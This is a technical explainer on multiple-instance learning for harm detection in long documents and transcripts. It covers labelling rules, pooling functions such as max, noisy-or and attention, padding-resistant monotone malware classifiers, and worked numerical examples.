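# Multiple-instance learning for detecting harm in long documents and transcripts

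## Documents as bags of spans, and the rules that turn spans into a label

Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier on groups of items when the groups have labels but the individual items do not. The classifier then predicts labels for new groups, and its users often also want to know which item was responsible for the label. Researchers first used the method on drug molecules in the 1990s and have since applied it to medical images, malware and text. In work on language model safety, the group is a document or conversation, and the items are its sentences, turns or passages. A detector has to give a conversation of two hundred turns a single label, even if only one turn is harmful.

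People who build harm detectors disagree about how to get from a document's spans to a single label. Some score each span separately and keep the highest score. Others let the model learn how much each span should count, an approach that researchers have tested most thoroughly on scans of human tissue. Others give the entire document to one model and use its judgement. Which approach suits a given kind of harm depends on how the spans make the document harmful. Computer scientists had catalogued the main ways this can happen by 2010.

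### Why harm labels sit on whole documents

Online platforms collect much of their evidence of harm through routine operation, such as when a reader reports an article or a moderator bans a user. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022) call these records "natural labels" in *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*. Natural labels already exist in large numbers, whereas annotating individual sentences is expensive and has to be redone for each new platform or language. However, they apply to a whole article, user or dialogue and don't show which sentence is offensive.

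AI companies act on similarly coarse units. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 and counted 35,000 appeals in the same months (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company finds violations through its own proactive detection systems and user reports. A ban covers everything the account's owner wrote, which may run to hundreds of conversations. A training label based only on the ban therefore does not identify which conversation or message led to it.

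A language model can produce finer labels, but they have drawbacks. *From Judgment to Interference*, a 2025 paper on stopping harmful responses while a model is still writing them, uses a language model to split each response into sentences and mark each one 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. In the sample answer provided with the instructions, a sentence warning of legal consequences gets a 0 and a sentence introducing steps for injuring a public figure gets a 1. The model's instructions are to look at the user's request first and then pick out the "most harmful and sensitive" sentences. Labels made this way are partly relative, since a sentence marked harmless beside a worse one might have received a 1 in a milder response. They also carry over the labelling model's errors.

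A bag is the labelled whole, here a document or a conversation. A span, called an "instance" in the technical literature, is one item in the bag, such as a sentence, a turn, a chunk of fixed length or a single token (a word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit). A document label applies to the whole bag without indicating which span caused it, while a span label applies to one span. A witness is a positive span that makes its bag positive. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, credit the idea to an early method that inferred a bag's label from its highest-scoring item.

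The harmful share, the fraction of a text that harmful spans take up, varies widely between settings. Liu and colleagues built two collections of Twitter posts. Offensive posts make up 40.5% of the positive bags in the first, which groups two to eight posts on similar topics, and 53.7% in the second, which groups a post with its replies. Carbonneau and colleagues observe in their survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) that often only small passages or specific words determine a document's class, so the proportion can be quite low. If a conversation has two hundred equally long turns and one is a threat, the harmful share is 0.5%, about one-eightieth of the share in the first Twitter collection. Results from short, densely offensive bags may therefore transfer poorly to long transcripts.

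### The drug-activity problem of 1997

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) named the problem in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, which opens with a story about a locksmith. Each member of an office staff carries a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith wants to work out what shape of key opens that door. The staff hand over their whole chains without saying which key is the right one, and the locksmith may not try any of the keys in the lock.

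Their real interest was in pharmaceuticals. Most drugs work by binding to a pocket in a much larger molecule, and how well they bind depends largely on shape. A drug molecule can take many shapes by rotating around some of its internal bonds, so the molecule is like the key chain and each shape is like a key. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape it binds in.

The team chose musk compounds as a test case, which human experts had judged by smell. They described each shape with 162 distances from a central point to the molecule's surface and four measurements of an oxygen atom's position. The first data set held 92 molecules with 476 shapes in total. The second held 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, or about 65 per molecule.

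Their best algorithm grew a box in this 166-dimensional space from a single shape, searching for the smallest box that covered at least one shape of every musk molecule and no shape of any other molecule. It then widened the box's edges using a statistical rule. On the second data set, it classified 89.2% of molecules correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. C4.5, a standard decision-tree program that did not account for the ambiguity, classified 58.8% correctly, less than the 61.8% that would come from always guessing "not musk".

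The cause of that failure is directly relevant to long documents. C4.5 wrongly classified 35 of the 63 non-musk molecules as musk. A molecule counts as musk if any one of its shapes does, so a molecule with 65 shapes has 65 chances of a false alarm. These false alarms don't explain the whole gap, because the winning method also had the advantage of using a box, which happened to suit the musk problem. A fairer comparison is between the winning box and one drawn around every shape of every musk molecule, as though all the shapes smelled of musk. The second box scored 72.6%, almost 17 percentage points lower. These estimates are rough because there were only about a hundred molecules. Dietterich and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 83.2% to 95.2% for their best method.

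### The one-harmful-span rule

Let a document contain n spans with labels y₁ to yₙ, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless, and let Y be the document label. The definition from 1997 then becomes

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ).

Under the standard multiple-instance assumption, a document is harmful if and only if at least one of its spans is. A plainer name for this is the "one-harmful-span rule". Because every label is either 0 or 1, the document's label is the maximum of its span labels, which is the same as their logical "or".

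A negative document label gives much more information about the spans than a positive one. If the document label Y is 0, every span label must be 0, but if Y is 1, it follows only that at least one span label is 1. A conversation of forty turns, for example, has 2⁴⁰ possible labellings, or roughly 1.1 trillion. A negative document label is consistent with only one of them, the labelling in which every turn is harmless, and a positive label rules out only that one. Maron and Lozano-Pérez made the same point about molecules in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*. If a molecule binds, any of its shapes could be responsible, but if it fails to bind, none of its shapes can bind.

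Unlike in ordinary classification, the labels "harmful" and "safe" therefore cannot be swapped. If they were, a conversation would be safe as soon as it contained one safe turn. Raff and Holt describe the same asymmetry as a default, in which a bag is negative unless it contains a positive item, and other items have no effect. They connect this with a known attack on antivirus software, in which an attacker pads a malicious file with innocuous content until the scanner passes it. Under the one-harmful-span rule, such padding cannot change a harmful label, because adding items never lowers a maximum. A model trained on bags does not necessarily have this property, as Raff and Holt's tests of popular models showed.

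A negative label is useful only to the extent that it is accurate. Dietterich and colleagues used only compounds that had appeared in at least two publications and on which all the published judgements agreed. An unreported conversation has had no comparable check, and may never have been read by anyone but its author. If a developer treats the absence of a report as a negative label, every overlooked threat and the text around it will be labelled harmless in the training data.

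The rule also makes positive labels more common as bags grow. In the training portion of the topic-grouped collection from Liu and colleagues, 33.2% of the posts are offensive but 76.0% of the bags are. If a third of all posts were offensive and bags formed at random, a bag of two would have about a 56% chance of containing at least one offensive post, and a bag of five would have a chance of 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Liu and colleagues computed the document labels by applying the rule to existing labels on single posts, so their labels always follow it, but a moderator's decisions to ban people may not.

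### Rules that count, combine and cancel

*A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* (Foulds and Frank, 2010) describes the alternative assumptions that had been proposed by then. One of its observations explains why text needs them. The shapes of a molecule are alternative versions of one thing, whereas the passages of a document are parts of a larger thing and exist side by side. When an object is made of parts, a single part may not settle the label. The paper uses a picture of a beach as an example. Sand alone could mean a desert and water alone could mean an ocean, so no one region makes it a picture of a beach.

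Spans can be of several kinds, such as threats, insults and requests for a home address. Raff and Holt express the rules for turning spans into a label in one general form, Y = g(N₁, …, N_K), where Y is the document's label, N₁ to N_K are the numbers of spans of each kind, and g is some function of those counts. Spans of no relevant kind don't affect the label.

Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, arranged three such rules in a hierarchy. Under the presence rule, a bag is positive when every required kind occurs:

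Y = 1 if and only if Nₖ ≥ 1 for every required kind k.

In the language of keys, the door now has several different locks, and a useful key chain must have a key for each. The threshold rule raises the required number, possibly by a different amount for each kind:

Y = 1 if and only if Nₖ ≥ tₖ for every required kind k.

With a single kind, this is a minimum number of harmful spans. A forum that tolerates one rude remark and acts on the third follows a threshold rule with t = 3. The count rule adds an upper limit zₖ:

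Y = 1 if and only if tₖ ≤ Nₖ ≤ zₖ for every required kind k.

Weidmann and colleagues illustrate the count rule with a company whose departments work well only when each receives neither too few orders nor too many. Every rule in the hierarchy includes the simpler ones as special cases, and the rule that one harmful span makes a document harmful is the presence rule with one required kind of span. For harmful text, an upper limit on the number of spans of a given kind is hard to justify. The one important exception is a limit of zero, which lets a span of that kind cancel the harmful label.

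When a positive label requires several kinds of span to occur together, a negative document can still contain some of those kinds. For example, many safe conversations about deliveries and weddings include a request for an address. A learner that searches for spans that never appear in safe documents will discard the address request as irrelevant, and Weidmann and colleagues expect such learners to fail on these problems. Their own method divides the space of possible items into regions, counts how many items of each bag fall into each region, and trains an ordinary classifier on the counts. On artificial data with two required kinds, and with a step that removed irrelevant features, it reached between 94% and 100% accuracy, while a support vector machine (a standard classifier) adapted to bags reached between 79% and 84%. The data were short bit strings generated to fit the presence rule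 exactly, so the result shows that a learner can recover such a rule under clean conditions, but it is weak evidence about messy text.

A different extension, which Foulds and Frank attribute to Scott and colleagues, requires only some of the kinds:

Y = 1 if and only if at least r of the k listed kinds occur.

A policy such as "any two of these five warning signs" is an r-of-k rule. Weidmann's hierarchy cannot express this policy, because it requires every listed kind of span to be present. The r-of-k rule cannot set a minimum number of spans of one kind, because it depends only on whether each kind occurs.

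In all these rules most spans of a long document have no influence. Collective rules give every span a say. If pᵢ is the probability that span i is harmful when read alone, the simplest collective rule is the average:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Carbonneau and colleagues place the old practice of classifying a text by its word frequencies in this family, with a first use in 1954. Foulds and Frank also give a weighted version, in which each span has a positive weight wᵢ:

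P = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The weighted average comes very close to the one-harmful-span rule when harmful spans get large weights and the rest get weights near zero. Attention pooling has the same mathematical form, with learned weights that sum to one, although it usually averages the vectors that represent the spans instead of their probabilities. A weighted average of probabilities can never exceed the largest one, so a document's probability can't be higher than that of its worst span, whatever the weights. Two innocuous messages that are dangerous only in combination therefore stay below the threshold.

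A signed sum escapes this limit because it does not divide by the weights:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b, with Y = 1 if and only if S ≥ 0.

Here cᵢ is +1 for a span that points towards harm and −1 for one that points away from it, and the constant b sets how much evidence is needed for a positive label. Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, and negative spans can cancel positive ones.

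Cancellation matters when text reports harm without committing it. A newspaper's account of a trial may quote a threat word for word. If the quoted sentence has a positive span label, the one-harmful-span rule labels the whole article harmful, regardless of its other content. Scott and colleagues handle such cases with "repulsion points", kinds of item that a positive bag may contain only in limited numbers. Foulds and Frank note that a count rule can have the same effect by setting the maximum for some kind to zero, for example N(threat) ≥ 1 and N(attribution) = 0, where an attribution is a sentence that credits the words to someone else.

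Both devices share a weakness because a bag has no order. An attribution anywhere in the text cancels a threat anywhere else in it, so an article that quotes one threat and makes another would pass. A genuine threat followed by a line crediting a newspaper would also pass, which means a writer could again hide a threat by adding harmless text, as the one-harmful-span rule had prevented.

Splitting the text into different spans can sometimes avoid this problem. If the quotation and its attribution fall in the same span, an annotator or a good classifier can label that span harmless, and the one-harmful-span rule works again. Carbonneau and colleagues list words, sentences, passages and paragraphs among the units that researchers have used. The choice of unit affects which rule fits. If the whole document is a single span, the one-harmful-span rule holds trivially, and the label depends entirely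 on the model that reads the document.

*Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017) treats the label of a review as an unknown function of the labels of its segments, and its model learns how to combine its predictions for the segments. A label rule defines what makes a document harmful, while a pooling rule is the formula a model uses to turn many span scores or span vectors into one document score. A developer can choose any pooling rule, but the model will make errors when that rule cannot express the label rule that produced the training labels.

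### One conversation under each rule

Span scores for harmful text commonly come from a guardrail model or an activation probe. A guardrail model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text.

Suppose a classifier scores each of eight messages that a user sends a chatbot about a former business partner, and the conversation has four versions. In the threat version, one message says the user will burn down the partner's shop (0.95). In the insult version, four messages call the partner mildly rude names (0.30 each). In the address version, one message asks where the partner lives (0.20) and a later one vows that the partner will get what is coming (0.40). In the news version, the user pastes in the same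 arson threat from a court report (0.95) and says in another message that the words come from a newspaper. All other messages in the four versions, including the one that mentions the newspaper, score 0.05. A human reader would probably call the threat, insult and address versions harmful and the news version safe.

| Rule | Threat | Insults | Address and vow | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful span (highest score at least 0.5) | harmful | safe | safe | harmful |
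| At least three insults or threats | safe | harmful | safe | safe |
| Both an address request and a vow | safe | safe | harmful | safe |
| Between three and six insults | safe | harmful | safe | safe |
| Any two of threat, address request, vow | safe | safe | harmful | safe |
| A threat and no attribution | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| Plain average at least 0.5 | safe (0.16) | safe (0.18) | safe (0.11) | safe (0.16) |
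| Weighted average, threats counting twentyfold | harmful (0.72) | safe (0.18) | safe (0.11) | harmful (0.72) |
| Signed sum at least 0 | harmful (+1.5) | harmful (+1.5) | harmful (+0.5) | safe (−2.5) |

The plain average gives four mild insults a higher score than a threat of arson. Lowering its threshold to 0.15 would flag the threat, but would also flag the news report and still miss the request for an address. Adding twenty harmless messages to the threat version would lower its score from 0.16 to 0.08. This is called dilution, where a harmful span affects the document score less as harmless text accumulates. The weighted average flags the threat version but cannot flag the address version, whose highest span score is 0.40.

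The signed sum matches the human reader in all four versions because its weights were chosen to do so: +4 for a threat, +1 for an insult, +1.5 each for an address request and a vow, −4 for an attribution, almost nothing for other messages, and a constant of −2.5. It fails on slightly different conversations. For example, two address requests and no vow give +0.5, a false alarm, because the sum treats two signals of one kind the same as one of each kind. Oddly, the count rule in the table would label the conversation safe if it contained a seventh insult.

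A policy that covered all four versions would combine several rules, flagging a document if it contained a threat without attribution, or three insults, or an address request together with a vow. Actual moderation policies probably have this mixed form. If so, a set of banned accounts contains some bags with a single witness and others with none, and a learner that assumes the same rule for every bag will apply the wrong rule to part of its training data.

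Three measures describe how well a detector does on a set of documents. The miss rate is the fraction of harmful documents that it labels safe. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of safe documents that it flags. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful document scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half.

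In the invented example, the one-harmful-span rule misses two of the three harmful versions and flags the only safe one, for a miss rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The plain average with a threshold of 0.5 misses all three harmful versions and raises no false alarms. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing would give 0.5. The signed sum has an AUC of 1 in this example and the plain average has 0.5. The highest span score has only 0.17, because the quoted threat ties with the real one and outranks the other two harmful versions. Raff and Holt use values below 0.5 as a diagnostic sign, since a model that had learned nothing would score near 0.5 and a lower score suggests that the model learned a relationship backwards. AUC does not depend on any threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss many harmful documents at the false-alarm rate its operator can accept.

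## The case for scoring each span and keeping the highest score

If one harmful span is enough to make a document harmful, the document's score should be the highest score among its spans:

P = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ),

where pᵢ is the score that a classifier gives to span i alone. This pooling rule, max pooling, has the same form as the one-harmful-span rule. A classifier that scored every span correctly would therefore label every document correctly, regardless of length. A plain average would still suffer from dilution.

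Max pooling also identifies the span that determined the document's score. A moderator reviewing a flagged conversation can go straight to the highest-scoring turn, judge whether the classifier was right about it, and show it to a user who appeals.

Taking the highest score also resists padding with harmless text. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained ordinary word-based spam filters on two public email collections, then added to each spam message the words that the filters associated most strongly with legitimate mail. Adding seven words got every message past one filter, and four were enough for the other. Max pooling prevents harmless spans from cancelling out a harmful one in this way, provided that the classifier scores each span independently. If it reads neighbouring spans as context, added harmless text can change the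 harmful span's score.

### Guessing the witness and refitting

*Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning* (Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann, 2002) trained span classifiers from document labels by alternating between guessing the witnesses and refitting the classifier. It adapted the support vector machine, which in its simplest form scores a span x as w·x + b and chooses the weights w and constant b that separate the two classes by the widest margin.

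Their mi-SVM method treats the missing span labels as unknowns and solves for them together with the weights. With yᵢ = +1 for a harmful span and −1 for a harmless one, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ), subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all spans in the training data. A smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin, ξᵢ measures how far span i falls short of that margin, and C sets the penalty for falling short. The guessed labels must also obey the one-harmful-span rule. Trying all possible labellings would take too long, so Andrews and colleagues used a loop:

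1. Label every span of every harmful document as harmful.
2. Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the current labels.
3. Relabel each span in the harmful documents by the sign of its score.
4. If a harmful document has no harmful span left, label its highest-scoring span as harmful.
5. Return to step 2 until the labels stop changing.

MI-SVM, the other method from Andrews and colleagues, uses a single span, called the witness, to represent each harmful document. It first represents the document as the average of its spans and fits the classifier. It then replaces the average with the highest-scoring span and refits, repeating until the chosen spans stop changing. The other spans in a harmful document do not affect the fit, while every span in a harmless document still constrains it. They recommend mi-SVM when the goal is to label spans accurately and MI-SVM when only the document label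 matters.

Andrews and colleagues tested both methods on medical articles, which they split into overlapping windows of at most 50 words. Across seven subject categories, the linear versions averaged 81.4% accuracy for mi-SVM and 80.1% for MI-SVM, compared with 77.0% for an earlier multiple-instance method. Each method beat the other by more than six percentage points in at least one category. Both training loops can settle on a poor set of witnesses when no small change improves the fit. Andrews and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied how many labels the loop updated at once.

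### mi-Net and its narrow training signal

A neural network can learn from document labels without a separate guessing step. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks*, gave the name mi-Net to a design that dates from the early 2000s. Three layers transform the features of each span, a fourth turns them into a probability pᵢ, and a pooling layer combines the probabilities into P, in the standard version by taking the maximum. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss,

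L = −Y log P − (1 − Y) log(1 − P),

where Y is the document label. The loss is large when the network is confident and wrong.

The mi-Net model averaged 73.7% accuracy on twenty collections of newsgroup posts in which only 3% of the posts in a positive bag came from the target topic. A variant called MI-Net, which pools the span vectors into one document vector before classifying it, reached 76.6%. However, Raff and Holt point out that MI-Net can learn to treat the absence of some span as a sign of harm. Taking the highest span score, as mi-Net, mi-SVM and MI-SVM do, prevents this.

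The main difficulty with max pooling arises in training. A network learns by following the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each span's score would change the loss. For the maximum,

∂P/∂pᵢ = 1 for the highest-scoring span, and 0 for every other span.

Suppose that early in training, a harmful conversation contains a greeting that scores 0.52 and a threat that scores 0.48. The update uses only the greeting and raises its score, so its lead is likely to be larger on the next pass. Harmless conversations can correct the mistake, because training lowers the greeting's score when it is the highest-scoring span in one of them. An early error is therefore most likely to persist when the wrong span is common in harmful documents and rare in harmless ones, as with slang from a forum that produced most of the harmful examples.

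*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) measured the effect in sound detection, using networks trained on ten-second recordings whose labels named the sounds but not their timing. The max-pooling network found only 27.7% of the one-second segments that contained a labelled sound, while the average-pooling network found 48.5%. The max-pooling network was right more often when it marked a segment (49.0% against 36.0%), but it scored lowest of the five pooling rules at naming the sounds in a whole recording. Its F1 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) was 45.3%, against 48.5% to 50.0% for the others.

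More training data seems to help. With a deeper network and two million recordings instead of 50,000, max pooling reached an F1 of 52.6% on whole recordings, within the range of the other four rules, but it was still worse than them at locating the sounds. A harm detector trained this way might classify whole documents well but flag only some of the harmful passages for a moderator.

### Softer versions of the maximum

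Several pooling rules stay close to the maximum but let more than one span contribute to training. Noisy-or, which *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) traces to Maron and Lozano-Pérez, gives the probability that at least one span is harmful if the spans are independent:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Log-sum-exp, which Ramon and De Raedt introduced to multiple-instance networks in 2000, has an adjustable constant r. The result approaches the maximum when r is large and the average when r is small:

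P = (1/r) log[(exp(rp₁) + exp(rp₂) + … + exp(rpₙ)) / n].

The top-k mean averages only the k highest scores, written here in descending order:

P = (p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ₖ₎) / k.

For three spans that score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, noisy-or gives 1 − (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.937. Log-sum-exp with r = 10 gives 0.79, and the mean of the top two is 0.60. The table compares these results with those for three other invented documents.

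| Pooling rule | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 97 spans at 0.05 | 100 spans at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-or | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 10 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Mean of top 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Log-sum-exp still dilutes a high score somewhat because it divides by the number of spans. Once a document has at least k spans, padding it with harmless text doesn't lower the top-k mean, but the top-k mean scores a single threat too low. If one span scores 0.95 and all the others 0.05, the mean of the top three is only 0.35.

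In return, these rules spread the training signal across spans. For the greeting, which scored 0.52, and the threat, which scored 0.48, log-sum-exp with r = 10 splits the signal about 60 to 40, and the mean of the top two splits it equally. As one span's score rises above the others, log-sum-exp gives that span more of the signal. With scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the top span receives more than 99%.

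Noisy-or has a more serious problem with long documents, since it can give a document a score of 0.99 when each of its hundred spans is almost certainly harmless. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found the same effect in speech recognition. They trained their networks on labels that listed the speech sounds in each utterance, but not their timing or order. On the test recordings, the max-pooling network had an error rate of 40.7% and the noisy-or network 91.5%. In one utterance, the noisy-or network gave a sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 frames. These combined to 0.93, so raising any of them would have reduced the training loss only slightly. Neighbouring frames are also correlated, as are sentences in a conversation, so noisy-or penalises one mistake many times.

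In the same study, noisy-or nearly matched max pooling at naming the sounds in ten-second recordings, with an F1 of 49.6% against 50.1%. Noisy-or can therefore work as a document score even when its span scores are useless as evidence. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) also notes that multiplying many small numbers can produce a result too small for the computer to represent. Adding their logarithms instead avoids this problem.

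### Training on one patch per slide

The best-known large test of training on the top-scoring item is *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019), which used 44,732 whole-slide images (very large scans of tissue slides) from 15,187 patients. The labels came from existing diagnoses, and nobody marked the tumours on the images. The task resembles finding one threat in a long transcript, because a prostate cancer diagnosis can rest on less than 1% of the tissue.

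On each pass through the data, the network scored every patch of every slide. It then trained only on the highest-scoring patch of each slide, with the slide's label as the patch's label. At test time, each slide's score was its highest patch score. The AUC was 0.986 for prostate cancer, 0.986 for a common skin cancer and 0.965 for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Specialists who reviewed the errors of a closely related model found 23 lymph-node slides with wrong labels, and correcting them raised that model's AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. Because the specialists checked only slides the model had got wrong, the corrections could only improve its result.

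Campanella and colleagues estimated that good performance generally requires at least 10,000 slides. They also warned that max pooling "is not robust", because one misread patch can cause a healthy slide to be classified as positive. To address this, they passed the most suspicious patches to a second network that considered them together. This raised the AUC for prostate cancer to 0.991 but made no significant difference for the other two cancers.

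### Monotone malware detectors

Malware researchers value the maximum for its resistance to padding. They call a classifier f monotone if increasing any feature can never lower its score:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* why monotone classifiers suit malware detection. An attacker can easily make a program import extra library functions, but removing a function that the program needs may break it. Attackers also want malware to look safe, while hardly anyone wants safe software to look malicious. A monotone classifier therefore prevents attackers from evading detection by adding imports, which leaves only the more difficult attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that, with suitable processing of the features, every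 robust malware detector can be rewritten as a monotone one.

A network can use max pooling internally and still not be monotone. MalConv, a malware detector that reads a file's raw bytes, max-pools vectors of internal features, but its final layer can count some of those features as evidence of safety. When Fleshman and colleagues appended bytes chosen to look benign, 95.4% of the malicious files they tested escaped detection. They then retrained the network with no negative weights, so that features could count only towards malice, and the figure fell to 0.6%. Those remaining files escaped because of a flaw in how MalConv handled the filler at the end of short files.

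The constraint lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%. On the two email collections, it stopped the added-word attack completely, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on one and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the other. In text, then, ignoring evidence that a message is harmless can reduce accuracy substantially. Microsoft has run monotone models alongside ordinary classifiers in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. The monotone models detect less malware overall but catch some attacks that the ordinary classifiers miss.

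A recent design links this work directly to multiple-instance learning. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, treat an Android app as a bag of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A network turns each string into a vector, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. If r(S) is the pooled vector of an app S and o is any set of added strings, then

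r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S).

The final layer has no negative weights, so a larger pooled vector can never produce a lower score. None of the five attacks tested, each of which could add as many as 100 pieces of benign code, got a detected app past the model. Only the final layer is constrained, so the network that processes each string can still learn any weights, and the model matched the best detectors on unaltered apps.

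These guarantees cover only additions, and someone writing a threat can rephrase it more easily than a malware author can rewrite a working program. A monotone detector also cannot use an attribution in one span to discount a quoted threat in another, so it raises false alarms on news reports, as the one-harmful-span rule does.

### Chunking without new training

A developer who already has a guardrail model can use the maximum without training anything. The developer splits a text into chunks, runs the model on each one, and flags the text if any chunk's score reaches a threshold t:

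flag the text if and only if max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ t.

Because the model has already learned to classify short texts, there is no need to infer from document labels which spans are harmful. Keeping the highest score also works for an activation probe that scores each token. However, the threshold may need to rise, because every extra span adds another chance of a false alarm.

If chunks don't overlap, a boundary can split even a two-word phrase. Starting a new 50-word chunk every 25 words ensures that any passage of up to 26 words fits entirely within at least one chunk, but it roughly doubles the computation.

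Fixed-length chunks also weaken the protection against padding. A sentence inserted at the start of a document shifts every later boundary, which can split a threat or surround it with different text. Splitting a conversation by turns avoids this problem when someone adds whole turns, but not when they add harmless text inside the threatening turn. Chunking also misses combinations such as the address request and the vow when they fall in different chunks. Longer chunks would catch more of these pairs, but each harmful sentence would make up a smaller part of its chunk.

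## The case for learning how much each span counts

Choosing a fixed pooling rule means guessing how much of a document the harm takes up. The maximum suits one threat in a long conversation, while the average suits abuse that runs through most of the messages. In attention pooling, a small neural network instead learns from the document labels how much weight each span should get.

Results on tissue scans show the appeal of learning the weights. *Dual-stream Multiple Instance Learning Network for Whole Slide Image Classification* (Li, Li and Eliceiri, 2020) compared pooling rules on two kinds of whole-slide image. On lymph-node slides, where tumour took up roughly 10% of the tissue or less, max pooling had an AUC of 0.864 and average pooling 0.762. On lung slides, where tumour filled more than 80% of the tissue and the task was to distinguish two cancers, average pooling did better, with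 0.937 against 0.901 for max pooling. Attention pooling, which learns the weights, matched max pooling on the lymph-node slides (0.865) and beat both fixed rules on the lung slides (0.949).

In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling gave two reasons for the method, this flexibility and the need for a doctor to be able to check the result. Networks that pool vectors tend to classify bags better than networks that pool scores, but they produce no score for any single item. Attention weights appear to supply one, because an item with a large weight contributed heavily to the pooled vector.

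### How the weights arise

Suppose a network has turned each of n spans into a vector hᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its content. A smaller network gives every span a raw score,

eᵢ = w·tanh(Vhᵢ),

where the matrix V and the vector w hold adjustable numbers, and tanh squeezes each number it receives into the range from −1 to 1. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one:

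aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)].

The document vector z is the weighted sum of the span vectors, and a final layer with weights c and constant b turns it into a probability:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ,

P = σ(c·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Because the weights sum to one, z stays on the same scale whether the document has ten spans or ten thousand.

Training adjusts all these numbers together, using the same cross-entropy loss as mi-Net. Nobody tells the network which spans deserve weight, but some algebra shows how document labels can teach it. Let sᵢ = c·hᵢ + b be the evidence of harm in span i alone, and let s = c·z + b be the evidence in the document. Since the weights sum to one, s = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, and

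∂s/∂eᵢ = aᵢ(sᵢ − s).

In a harmful document, training pushes the document's score s up, which raises the raw score of every span that looks more harmful than the document as a whole and lowers the others. Max pooling updates only the top span. In a safe document, training pushes s down, so weight moves towards the spans that look safest. Safe documents therefore have heavily weighted spans too, and a large weight doesn't prove that a span is harmful.

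The function tanh is almost a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which limits the patterns that the raw score can capture. Ilse and colleagues therefore proposed a gated version as well:

eᵢ = w·(tanh(Vhᵢ) ⊙ σ(Uhᵢ)).

Here U is another matrix of adjustable numbers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of σ(Uhᵢ) lies between 0 and 1, so it can leave the matching tanh entry nearly unchanged or shrink it close to zero.

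### Four messages, worked through

This example uses four messages to a chatbot, each represented by two invented numbers, one for violent language and one for mentions of a shop. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, which rarely have such clear meanings. Let V leave the vectors unchanged, and let w = (4, 1), c = (3, 0) and b = −3.

| Message | Vector | Raw score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
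| Question about the shop's hours | (0.1, 1) | 1.16 | 0.030 |
| Threat to burn the shop down | (2, 1) | 4.62 | 0.950 |
| Thanks | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.009 |

The threat's raw score is 4 × tanh(2) + tanh(1) = 4 × 0.964 + 0.762 = 4.62. The exponential of that score is about 101, and the exponentials for all four messages sum to 107, so the threat gets a weight of 0.95. The document vector is (1.90, 0.98), and the probability of harm is σ(3 × 1.90 − 3) = 0.94. With equal weights, the document vector would be (0.525, 0.525) and the probability would be only 0.19.

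Learned weights reduce dilution but do not eliminate it. Another 96 messages of thanks would each add exp(0) = 1 to the softmax total. The threat's weight and the document's probability would both fall to 0.50, while the threat's own score would stay at 0.95. Because tanh never exceeds 1, no raw score in this example can exceed 5, so enough harmless text will always outweigh the threat.

### What a weighted average can express

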